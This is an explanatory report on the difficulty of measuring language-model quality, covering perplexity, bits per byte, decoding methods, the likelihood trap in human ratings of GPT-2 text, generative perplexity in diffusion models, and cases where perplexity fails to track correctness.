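# Why language-model quality is hard to measure, even with full access to weights and logits

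## What full access to a model gives, and what a measurement of quality needs

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeating this operation produces essays, translations, code and conversation. A model's predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and inspect every intermediate result. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers see only the finished text.

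Evaluating a language model means finding out how good it is at something people want from it. Anyone with the weights can compute exactly how probable the model makes any text, but no known calculation on the weights alone gives the model's quality. People who evaluate published models still have to run tests, because judging quality requires knowing whether what the model writes does what people want, and the probabilities don't measure that.

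### From text to logits, and from logits to text

Before a model can process a text, a small program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Each token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models often has 100,000 entries or more. The network then computes one raw score, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Logits can be any real numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit $u_i$ and dividing by the total:

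$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

To write, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so the same prompt gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about a third of the time. A real vocabulary has many odd tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough for plain sampling to produce strange sentences.

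The usual compromise is a temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Changing the temperature changes the generated text without changing the weights, so a score for that text depends on both the model and the decoding setting.

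Training also prepares models for different tasks. A developer makes a base model by training a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model learns to continue documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or with four more questions, as in an exam paper. To make an instruction-tuned model, the developer trains the base model further on requests paired with suitable responses. Most developers then have people compare pairs of responses and train the model toward the preferred ones. Both kinds of model produce logits in the same way, but they suit different tests. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the probability a model gives to a correct answer can yield a useful ranking of base models, even ones that could not write a good answer unaided.

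### Log-likelihood, perplexity and bits per byte

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers shrink fast, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the text $x$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$:

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

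Long texts have lower log-likelihoods than short ones simply because they are long. Two other measures correct for this. Perplexity averages over the number of tokens, $N$. Bits per byte averages over $B$, the number of bytes a computer needs to store the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\ln p(x)}{N}\right) \qquad \mathrm{BPB}(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{B} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 \mathrm{PPL}(x)$$

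A tokenizer might split the sentence "The cat sat." into four tokens: "The", " cat", " sat" and the full stop. If a model gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/128, 1/16 and 1/4, chosen for easy arithmetic, their product is 1/65,536. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that product, −11.09. In base 2 it is −16, so the sentence's negative log-likelihood is 16 bits. That is 4 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2 to the power of 4, or 16. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The sentence is 12 bytes long, counting spaces and the full stop, so the model's score is 16/12 = 1.33 bits per byte.

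Suppose a second model splits the same sentence into 12 tokens, one per byte, and gives it the same probability.

| Tokenizer | Tokens | Log-likelihood | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation | 4 | −11.09 | 16 | 1.33 |
| Single bytes | 12 | −11.09 | 2.52 | 1.33 |

The two models assign the sentence the same probability, but the second looks far better on perplexity because it spreads the same 16 bits over three times as many tokens. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes this as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences. Bits per byte avoids the bias because a text has the same number of bytes whichever tokenizer is used. *Byte Language Models* (2026) therefore uses it on 18,523 held-out documents to compare models that split text differently.

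Models can be compared by bits per byte only on the same text. Khmer typically takes three bytes per character, while English takes one. If a model assigns the same probability to a Khmer sentence and its English translation, the Khmer will therefore get a lower, seemingly better figure. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested this with models of ten languages and found a rank correlation of −0.94 between bits per byte and the languages' byte counts.

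Even on the same text, some tokenizers still have a small advantage. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over its vocabulary. With a larger vocabulary, each token takes more bits but the text needs fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) found that untrained models score best on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 entries. Common tokenizers are built from data on which strings are frequent, so they give a model an advantage even before the network has learned anything. Bits per byte measures how compactly a model and its tokenizer together encode a text, but not how much each contributes.

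### Quality as an average over everything a model might write

All of these numbers are cheap. One pass through the network yields the logits at every position of a text, so the exact probability of a 100-token paragraph takes a single run. Quality has a different form. Let $q(x)$ stand for a judgment of a text $x$: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, say, or a reader's rating out of ten. The quality of a model, for a given prompt and decoding setting, is then the average judgment over everything it might write, with each text counted in proportion to its probability:

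$$Q = \sum_{x} p(x)\,q(x)$$

The weights let us compute $p$ but not $q$, which depends on facts about the world, on what the user wanted, or on a standard that somebody has to set. A strong model can judge its own answers, but nothing in the weights guarantees that its judgments are right. Measuring overall quality also requires averaging over the prompts that people will send, which can't be read from the weights either.

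The sum has too many terms to compute, even when $q$ is known. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $100{,}000^{100} = 10^{500}$ sequences of 100 tokens. If only ten tokens were sensible at each step, there would still be $10^{100}$ sensible sequences, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

Perplexity is also an average and needs no judge, but it measures how well a model predicts texts that people have already written, while quality concerns the texts the model itself writes. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an argument that shows how much the two can differ. A model with an excellent log-likelihood is used to build a second model, which samples from the original in one case out of a hundred and otherwise emits random noise. Ninety-nine of every hundred texts from the second model are garbage, but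 it gives every text at least a hundredth of the probability that the original gave it, so the log-likelihood of any document falls by at most ln 100, or about 4.61. Over a document of 1,000 tokens, a fall of that size would raise a perplexity of 16 to about 16.07.

Theis and colleagues wrote about models of images, but the inequality holds for text as well. The opposite case is also easy to construct. A program that reprints one of a thousand stored essays produces well-written text but gives almost no probability to anything new. Nobody deliberately trains models like these, so the argument proves only that a model can do well on probability and badly on quality, or the reverse. Experiments are needed to show how far the two diverge in real models.

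Evaluators can estimate $Q$ by sampling $n$ texts from the model, judging each one, and averaging the judgments. The estimate has some random error, which more samples reduce. If a model does something only rarely, with probability $p$, estimating $p$ this way may take on the order of $1/p$ samples, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) notes. A fault that appears once in a million answers may therefore take about a million samples to find.

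In one narrow setting, the weights can replace sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing the average output of simple networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The method tracks statistical summaries of the network's internal values from layer to layer. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the better versions had a mean squared error 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of compute. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

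The method has good guarantees only for random networks, not trained ones, and it requires a formula for the inputs and for the quantity to average. Board games and formal mathematics can supply such formulas because their rules determine who won or whether a proof is valid, but there is no formula for whether a reply to a worried patient is helpful. Better algorithms might avoid the need to go through all $10^{500}$ texts, but the evaluator would still have to define $q$.

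### Deciding whether an answer is right

$q$ is hard to automate even for a plain factual question. If the question is what year the American Civil War ended, "1865", "eighteen sixty-five" and "the year Lincoln was shot" are all correct. A program that searches replies for "1865" would reject the last two and accept "certainly not 1865". Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. A grader has to recognize when two sentences express the same content in different words, and the best automatic tools for this are language models, the same kind of system being evaluated.

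Evaluators have three ways to deal with the difficulty of grading open-ended answers, and each has drawbacks. First, they can restrict the answers so that a machine can check them, usually by making the question multiple choice, but then the model no longer has to produce its own answer. A few fields avoid this problem because they have practical verifiers, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. Second, evaluators can use software to grade the answers. Older measures count the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer. Newer ones use a language model as the grader, but grading remains difficult because that model makes mistakes too. Third, evaluators can pay experts, who are slow and expensive and also have biases.

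The probability a model gives to the reference answer depends partly on how the model words its answers, so it can differ between equally good models. Suppose two models each answer the Civil War question correctly 90% of the time. The first always writes "1865" when it is right. The second divides its correct answers equally between "1865" and "in 1865". They are equally good sources of information, but the first gives the reference "1865" a probability of 0.9, for a log loss of 0.15 bits, and the second gives it 0.45, for a log loss of 1.15 bits.

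Schaeffer and Koyejo proved that no choice of score removes this conflict. Log-likelihood is a strictly proper score, meaning that only the true distribution gets the best expected score. When two or more wordings lead to the same outcome, a score that is strictly proper for exact wordings must depend on how a model divides its probability among them, so it cannot depend on outcomes alone. The evaluator could in principle add up the probabilities of all the correct wordings, but that would require a list of them, and drawing up the list is the Key Problem again. On a multiple-choice item the list is short and complete, which is a large part of that format's appeal.

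### Reliability, validity, bias and variance

Since any practical test replaces the judgment people care about with something easier to apply, evaluators need a vocabulary for the ways in which a measurement can fail. A household thermometer is enough to introduce it. Suppose it always reads two degrees too high. It is reliable, because it gives the same answer each time, but it has a bias of two degrees. Another thermometer jumps about from one reading to the next and is right on average. It has no bias and a large variance, which is the statistician's measure of scatter. The two faults add up in a simple way:

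$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Averaging many readings reduces their variance but not their bias. Even with a perfect thermometer, a parent who uses temperature to judge how ill a child is may miss a serious illness that causes no fever. This is a failure of validity, because the thermometer accurately measures temperature but the parent needs to know the severity of the illness.

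*Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, traces most of the scatter in model scores to four causes: the wording of the prompt, the randomness of sampling, disagreement among graders, and the choice of questions. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding questions, for example, doesn't make graders agree. Bias is harder to notice than scatter because the scores can look stable. A grader that favors whichever answer comes first will do so on every repetition.

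Abilities such as reasoning are also hard to measure because, unlike a person's height, they can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the social science term "construct" for such a quantity, which tests can only indicate. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Psychologists assess it partly by checking whether different tests of the same ability correlate with each other, and correlate less with tests of other abilities.

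In the notation above, a benchmark replaces $q$ with a scoring rule $\hat q$. Taking ten times as many samples gives a more precise estimate of the average of $\hat q$, but it does not change the difference between $\hat q$ and $q$.

### What open weights do settle

Access to the weights still matters. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examined which conclusions researchers can safely draw from closed models, which return only text, and which ones need published weights. Much of their argument concerns knowing exactly which model was tested. A company can change a closed model without notice, or withdraw it. OpenAI released March 2023 and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and scores on a test of recognizing prime numbers differed by as much as 60% between the two versions of a model. Nobody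 can recheck the GPT-3.5 results, because neither version is still available. A saved copy of published weights stays fixed, although differences in hardware and software can still alter its output somewhat, so Michaelov and colleagues ask researchers to report those as well.

A closed product may also add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, search the web, call a calculator, filter the reply, and use an undisclosed decoding method. Its score reflects the whole system, and an outsider cannot tell how much the model contributed. With the weights, a researcher can run the model by itself under known settings.

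Access to the weights also lets researchers answer questions that they could not answer from text output. Suppose a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Researchers can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even though neither word may appear in its written continuation. Similarly, a doctor might want to know how much probability a model gives to its second and third diagnoses. The model's stated confidence is not a substitute, because a model that writes "80% sure" need not give that answer a probability of 80% in its output distribution.

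Full access lets an evaluator establish which model produced an answer, whether the model has changed since, and what it computed to produce the answer. Michaelov and colleagues consider this enough for sound evaluation and comparison of models, as far as the model's side of the experiment is concerned. It does not guarantee that the test questions are relevant or that the scores are valid measures of the ability in question. The weights also do not include a record of the training data, so someone who has all of them may still be unable to tell whether the model saw the test questions and answers during training, a problem known as contamination.

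## Probable text and good text: crowdworkers rate GPT-2's output

In open-ended writing, probability is not a good guide to quality, and searching for the continuation with the highest log-likelihood fails to produce good text, though translation software has long worked roughly this way. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how the method fails in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked people to rate text from GPT-2, a base model OpenAI released in 2019, and plotted the ratings against the probability GPT-2 gave each text. Earlier work had mostly looked at the extremes of the probability range.

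### Ratings rise with likelihood, then fall

The experiment used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. Each prompt was the first 20 words of an article from GPT-2's test set, and each continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, which made their log-likelihoods comparable. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 continuations to cover a wide range of log-likelihoods. After passing a short qualification test, 146 crowdworkers (136, according to the paper's appendix) rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

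Zhang and colleagues then averaged the ratings over groups of five continuations with similar log-likelihoods. The averages rose with log-likelihood up to −58.09, a perplexity of about 6.9 over 30 tokens, and then fell. They call this decline the "likelihood trap".

One of their prompts reports that the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, have won their first four games under a new coach, and breaks off at "Quarterback Matt Ryan has the". One continuation reads "team afloat and looks closer to the 2010 Atlanta Falcons", then moves on to a defender's record. It has a log-likelihood of −74. Another begins "team in the thick of the NFC South race", then copies the prompt from its first word. Its log-likelihood is −14, so GPT-2 rates the copy about $e^{60}$, or $10^{26}$, times more probable than the sensible continuation. A second prompt, about a company's phone menu, shows the same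 pattern and also includes a score for gibberish.

| Prompt | Continuation | Log-likelihood | Perplexity over 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcons | Repeats the prompt | −14 | 1.6 |
| Falcons | Reasonable | −74 | 11.8 |
| Phone menu | Repeats the prompt | −23 | 2.2 |
| Phone menu | Reasonable | −86 | 17.6 |
| Phone menu | Nonsense | −229 | about 2,070 |

The position of the peak is less certain than two decimal places suggest, because the curve has only 20 averaged points. The raters also disagreed a good deal. In a later check, five people judged the same pairs of continuations, and their agreement was 0.196 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed even less about the five-point labels that the curve uses. Still, average ratings from two separate panels, one recruited at midnight and one at noon, led to consistent conclusions about which decoding methods were better.

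Zhang and colleagues used the curve to design a decoder that they hoped would produce better text. It drew whole continuations from GPT-2, threw away any with a log-likelihood above the peak, and favored the most probable of the rest. It did worse than every other method they compared at the same level of diversity, which suggests that likelihood is a poor stand-in for quality even below the peak. The fixed cutoff was part of the problem, because it removed only 0.5% of GPT-2's random samples for one prompt but nearly half for some others.

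In a further test, workers compared pairs of continuations with equal log-likelihoods, one sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and the other without any adjustment. They clearly preferred the continuations sampled at 0.7. Log-likelihood could not have predicted this preference, since it was the same for both texts in each pair.

### Why the most probable text is dull or repetitive

Even for a perfect model, the most probable text would be odd. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about $10^{28}$ sequences of 60 heads and 40 tails, so real tosses come out near 60 heads and practically never all heads. A text made by choosing the most probable word at every step is unusual in the same way as the run of 100 heads.

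Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, proposed that readers prefer text that carries close to the model's average amount of information, known as its entropy. They measured a text's information by its negative log-likelihood and collected ratings of machine-written stories and news summaries. In the story results, human-written texts and the best-rated machine texts clustered around the entropy, while the worst-rated ones tended to carry far less information. Closeness to the entropy can't fully explain what readers prefer, though, because a model's own random samples also average out at its entropy, and Zhang's raters put unadjusted random samples last.

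GPT-2's tendency to repeat itself makes the problem worse. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that each time a phrase occurs, the model raises the probability that it will occur again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. After a few repetitions, the most probable continuation is another repetition, so greedy decoding keeps repeating the phrase.

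Holtzman and colleagues compared text from different decoding methods with human writing. They used each method to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from GPT-2, then computed the passages' perplexity under the same model. They also counted how many passages ended in a loop, defined as a phrase appearing at least three times in a row. One of the methods, beam search, keeps several partial texts going at once to find a more probable complete text.

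| Source of text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Unadjusted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Human-written text is much less probable under GPT-2 than the model's own greedy output. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language, since speakers avoid stating the obvious.

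Unadjusted sampling errs in the other direction because it picks too many odd tokens from the tail of the distribution, where the model's tiny probabilities are often too high. If this tail holds 5% of the probability, a 200-token passage will contain about ten tokens from it, and each one becomes part of the context for every later token.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, cuts off the tail by keeping, at each step, the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. It then rescales those probabilities to total 1 and samples from the set. In the four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, a threshold of 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", which total 0.92, so "that" drops out and "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.48. Unlike a fixed limit such as the top 40, the set shrinks when the model is nearly certain and grows when many words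 would do. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later gave a theoretical reason for cutting the tail by proving that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution.

Cutting improbable words also removes some that people use when they have something to say. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that in human-written book text, 55.5% of tokens from content words, such as nouns and verbs, fell outside the smallest GPT-2's ten most probable candidates, compared with 14.7% for function words.

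### An excellent likelihood and mostly noise

The trap concerns single texts that are too probable. A whole model can also have a very good likelihood but produce terrible output, like the mixture of Theis and colleagues that emits noise in 99 texts out of 100. Mixing in the noise lowers the log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) per document, which is small even for a short text. Over 100 tokens, it would raise a perplexity of 10 only to about 10.47.

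Zhang and colleagues attribute the same tendency in real models to the training objective. Training pushes a model to give high probability to the good texts in its data much more than it pushes the model to give low probability to bad ones.

The argument applies less well to chatbots, because such a mixture can still do well at tasks that begin from a given input, as Theis and colleagues show. The input is evidence about which part of the mixture is generating the text. Suppose the noise picks evenly among 50,000 tokens and the good model has a perplexity of 10. A sensible 20-token prompt then has a probability of about $10^{-20}$ under the good model and $10^{-94}$ under the noise, so the chance that the mixture continues with noise is about $10^{-72}$. To get bad answers, one would have to build a model that chooses at random between the good model and the noise again after each prompt.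 On a 30-token answer, the same loss of 4.61 nats would raise the perplexity from 10 to about 11.7, which is easier to notice.

### Grading generated text by its perplexity

This report has so far used perplexity to describe generated text, but many researchers also use it to judge quality. They generate text with one model, compute its perplexity under a second, fixed model, and treat lower perplexity as better writing. This "generative perplexity" differs from perplexity on held-out text, which is computed for every model on the same human-written documents.

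The practice is most common with diffusion language models. These typically start from a sequence of blanks or random tokens and fill in or revise many positions at once over a number of steps, so they can write faster than a model that produces one token at a time. Their exact text probabilities are generally impractical to compute, even with the weights, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every route by which the model could have arrived at the text. Researchers use generative perplexity instead.

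Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why it is a poor grade. For texts of $L$ tokens from a generator $G$, scored by a model $R$, it splits into two parts:

$$\ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = \frac{1}{L}\Big[H(G) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,R)\Big]$$

$H(G)$ is the entropy of the generator, which measures how varied its texts are, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far its distribution is from that of the scoring model. A generator can therefore improve its grade by becoming less varied. It gets the best possible grade by always printing the scoring model's most probable text. This can't happen with held-out text, because the entropy is then that of the documents and is the same for every model.

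Franca and Tong also built generators that need no training. One cycles through the 400 most common tokens in order, beginning with the comma, "the" and the full stop, until it has produced 1,024 tokens. Its output scores 19.6, against 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained diffusion model. The list repeats about two and a half times, which presumably makes most of the text easy to predict. To catch repetition, researchers often also report the variety of tokens within each text, but the cycling list scores higher than real text on that measure, at 5.93 against 5.48.

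Trained models can show a similar mismatch. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) compares an older diffusion model, MDLM, with DiDi-Instruct, a model trained to write well in few steps. Each model wrote 40 unprompted texts of 1,024 tokens at every combination of four step counts and two sampling settings. In all eight combinations, DiDi-Instruct's texts had lower perplexity under both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7.

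A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, then read the same texts in groups of eight, with the source system hidden. It rated each text's readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degeneration to produce a quality score out of ten, and sorted each group by content to produce a diversity score. With 16 steps and the standard setting, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 4.6 times lower than MDLM's, but both scored 3.77 for quality, and MDLM scored higher for diversity, 6.88 to 4.27. In the other seven conditions, MDLM also had the higher quality score.

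Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeats chunks of sensible sentences. Repeated chunks are fluent and easy to predict, so they lower perplexity without necessarily reducing the variety of tokens much. This is their impression from reading the texts, and they did not measure how much of the gap the repetition explains.

The quality result is less certain than the perplexity result. The 95% interval around the tie runs from −1.03 to 1.02 points, so a real difference of a point either way is possible, and only two of MDLM's seven leads have intervals that exclude zero. The study used four other judge models elsewhere, but this comparison relied on one, and judge models have biases. No people rated the texts. Still, the size of the perplexity lead shows that it predicted the judge's assessment poorly.

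The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of steering Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models toward or away from a topic, some of which cause repetitive output. They found that repetition and text length distort perplexity as a measure of fluency. The ratio of different words to total words tracked a judge model's fluency scores more closely than perplexity did. In this study people did check the judge, and their fluency scores on a three-point scale matched its scores for 1,004 of 1,188 texts.

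### Where likelihood does track quality

Likelihood still carries a lot of information about quality. On Zhang's curve, ratings rise with likelihood from gibberish up to the peak, and for many prompts nearly all of GPT-2's random samples lie on that rising side. An evaluator can therefore separate much of the broken text from the passable text using log-likelihood alone.

Perplexity is also a fairly good guide for tuning a single system. When Amin and colleagues compared different step counts and settings of DiDi-Instruct, leaving out runs with very few steps, lower perplexity went with higher judged quality, with a rank correlation of −0.93. For MDLM the correlation was −0.57 or −0.74, depending on the scoring model. When they pooled the two systems, it shrank to about −0.2, so perplexity was almost no help in choosing between them.

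Franca and Tong's data support generative perplexity more than their conclusions do. Nine people made 300 judgments comparing short openings written by twelve trained models. The paper recommends a judge model, Nemotron, over generative perplexity, and Nemotron's ranking of the twelve had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking. The same calculation using the paper's perplexities gives 0.66. One model, CoBit, accounts for most of the disagreement between perplexity and the human ranking. It has the lowest perplexity of the twelve but only the ninth-best human rating, and its texts closely resemble one another. Generative perplexity therefore did about as well as Nemotron on ordinary trained models, but Nemotron had an advantage with the deliberately broken generators, which it put at the bottom.

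### What likelihood would need in order to measure quality

Holtzman and colleagues suggest aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest possible perplexity. This rules out greedy decoding but little else. Sampling from the 640 most probable tokens produces text with a perplexity of 13.82, close to the 12.38 of human text, but the output still has coherence problems. The list of 400 common tokens also comes close to its human target.

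An evaluator also has to compare texts with each other. Amin and colleagues prove that if a test grades each text separately on two scores and averages them, some generator with at most two different texts can match any optimal trade-off between the scores. Better graders don't help, because the result holds for any pair of scores, including human ratings. The average judgment $Q$ has the same gap: a storyteller with one excellent story would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term for variety:

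$$G = Q + \lambda H$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's output and $\lambda$ is the weight given to variety, which should be small for translation and large for conversation. For a model that writes one token at a time, we can estimate $H$ from the weights alone. Meister and colleagues did this by drawing 100 samples per prompt and averaging their negative log-likelihoods. But somebody still has to choose $\lambda$, and measuring $Q$ still requires a reader who can tell a good continuation from a bad one of the same probability.

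## Choosing between models by perplexity: the copying and parity experiments

Developers often have to choose between several models, or between checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. They usually want the one that gets the most answers right, and a common method is to compare perplexity on held-out text. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) shows that perplexity can favor a different model, even on tasks with indisputable right answers. This can happen even though every candidate is scored on the same text, which makes the comparison look safer than using perplexity to grade a model's own writing.

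The experiments use log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, which equals the average negative log-likelihood per token. Developers call this number the loss when they track it during training. A model that assigned probability 1 to every correct token would have a log-perplexity of 0.

### A long string that the model must miscopy

The first task is to copy a string of bits. Given 01010 and a stop symbol, the model should write 01010. Veličković and colleagues prove that a model which confidently copies one long string must miscopy another that differs by a single bit, and that this error barely raises its log-perplexity.

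The proof uses a 2025 continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues about Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A Transformer combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, so changing one token among thousands usually changes the result only slightly. According to the theorem, for any ε > 0, if two inputs of equal length end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, their output probabilities differ by at most ε.

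1. Take a string α of N bits that the model copies correctly, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is below one half.
2. Flip one bit of α to make β. The strings differ in only 1/N of their positions, so for a large enough N the theorem applies.
3. Ask the model to copy β. Each bit of α still gets a probability of at least 1 − γ − ε, which is above one half. Greedy decoding therefore writes out α, which is wrong at the flipped bit.
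4. Compute the log-perplexity of the correct copy, β. The N − 1 unchanged bits each contribute about −ln(1 − γ) or less. The flipped bit contributes more, but only a limited amount, because the software keeps every probability above some tiny minimum. Dividing by N makes that contribution negligible.

As the strings get longer, the log-perplexity on β approaches that on α. If the model copies α with certainty, both approach zero. Suppose γ is 0.01 and the model gives the correct value of the flipped bit a probability of 0.01. The log-perplexity on α is then 0.0101, while on β it is 0.056 for 100 bits, 0.0146 for 1,000 bits and 0.0105 for 10,000 bits. The model doesn't copy β correctly at any of these lengths.

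Veličković and colleagues compute each probability given the model's own earlier output, whereas ordinary perplexity uses the correct earlier text. The argument still works with ordinary perplexity, because switching to it adds at most one more badly predicted position, right after the flipped bit.

The proof assumes greedy decoding and a bounded position encoding, a condition that most common encodings meet. It also assumes that the model can copy every prefix of an infinitely long string, which no real model has been shown to do. Sampling instead of greedy decoding gives a similar result if γ is small compared with 1/N. The model then writes something other than α with probability at most N(γ + ε), so with N = 1,000 bits and γ + ε = 0.0001, it still gives the wrong string, α, at least 90% of the time. The theorem does not give the string length at which a particular model fails.

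Veličković and colleagues therefore tried it on two models: a small Transformer they trained only to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B. For both models, α was all zeros and β was the same except for a final 1. As the strings got longer, the output distributions for α and β converged, and the probability of copying β correctly collapsed. The two log-perplexities also moved closer together.

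The Gemma results were noisy. Gemma's vocabulary contains far more than two bits and a stop symbol, and the model counts poorly, so it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. These predictions distorted both the probabilities and the perplexities, and Veličković and colleagues drew trend lines through the scatter. The results fit the theory, but a long row of zeros also tests counting, so they are less informative about how often such failures happen in ordinary text.

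### Perplexity on the tokens that matter

The flipped bit barely affects the log-perplexity because the formula averages its loss with the losses of thousands of easy bits. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already blamed averaging for a similar failure in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* They found almost no correlation between a model's perplexity on long documents and its ability to use a long prompt, although developers often cite low perplexity as evidence of that ability.

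In LongEval, one of the tests Fang and colleagues used, a model must find a number in one of many lines of text. The correct reply repeats some wording from the question and then gives the number. Any model can predict the repeated wording, but predicting the number requires using the long text. They tested two models with prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the rest of the reply was almost unrelated to it.

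Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked. To find them, Fang and colleagues use a second model and compare its prediction of each token with and without the distant text:

$$\mathrm{LSD}(t_i) = \log p(t_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}) - \log p(t_i \mid \text{the last } K \text{ tokens})$$

In the main experiment, K is 4,096. A token counts as a key token if this difference is above 2, so the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. Its log-probability given the full text must also be above −2, a probability of about 0.14, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with that text. On LongEval, the two criteria together separated answer tokens from other tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In a set of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2.

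LongPPL is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone. Fang and colleagues computed it on 50 government reports and compared it with scores on three benchmarks of long-prompt ability. A good measure should correlate with those scores at close to −1, since lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
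| LongPPL with gradual weights | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The version in the middle row weights every token instead of keeping only some, and it loses most of the benefit. The choice of the second model mattered less. Replacing Qwen2-72B-Instruct with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave correlations of −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. Fang and colleagues also gave important tokens extra weight in training, which raised one model's LongEval accuracy from 24% to 46%, but in another setup the gain was between zero and two points.

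This repair, LongPPL, needs the tested model's probability for each token, which access to the weights provides. But it works only for one ability, the use of distant context, and only on suitable texts. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL is often unstable on texts with fewer than ten key tokens and occasionally jumps to extremely large values. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried it on short texts of step-by-step reasoning, where its rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. These texts have little distant context for LongPPL to use.

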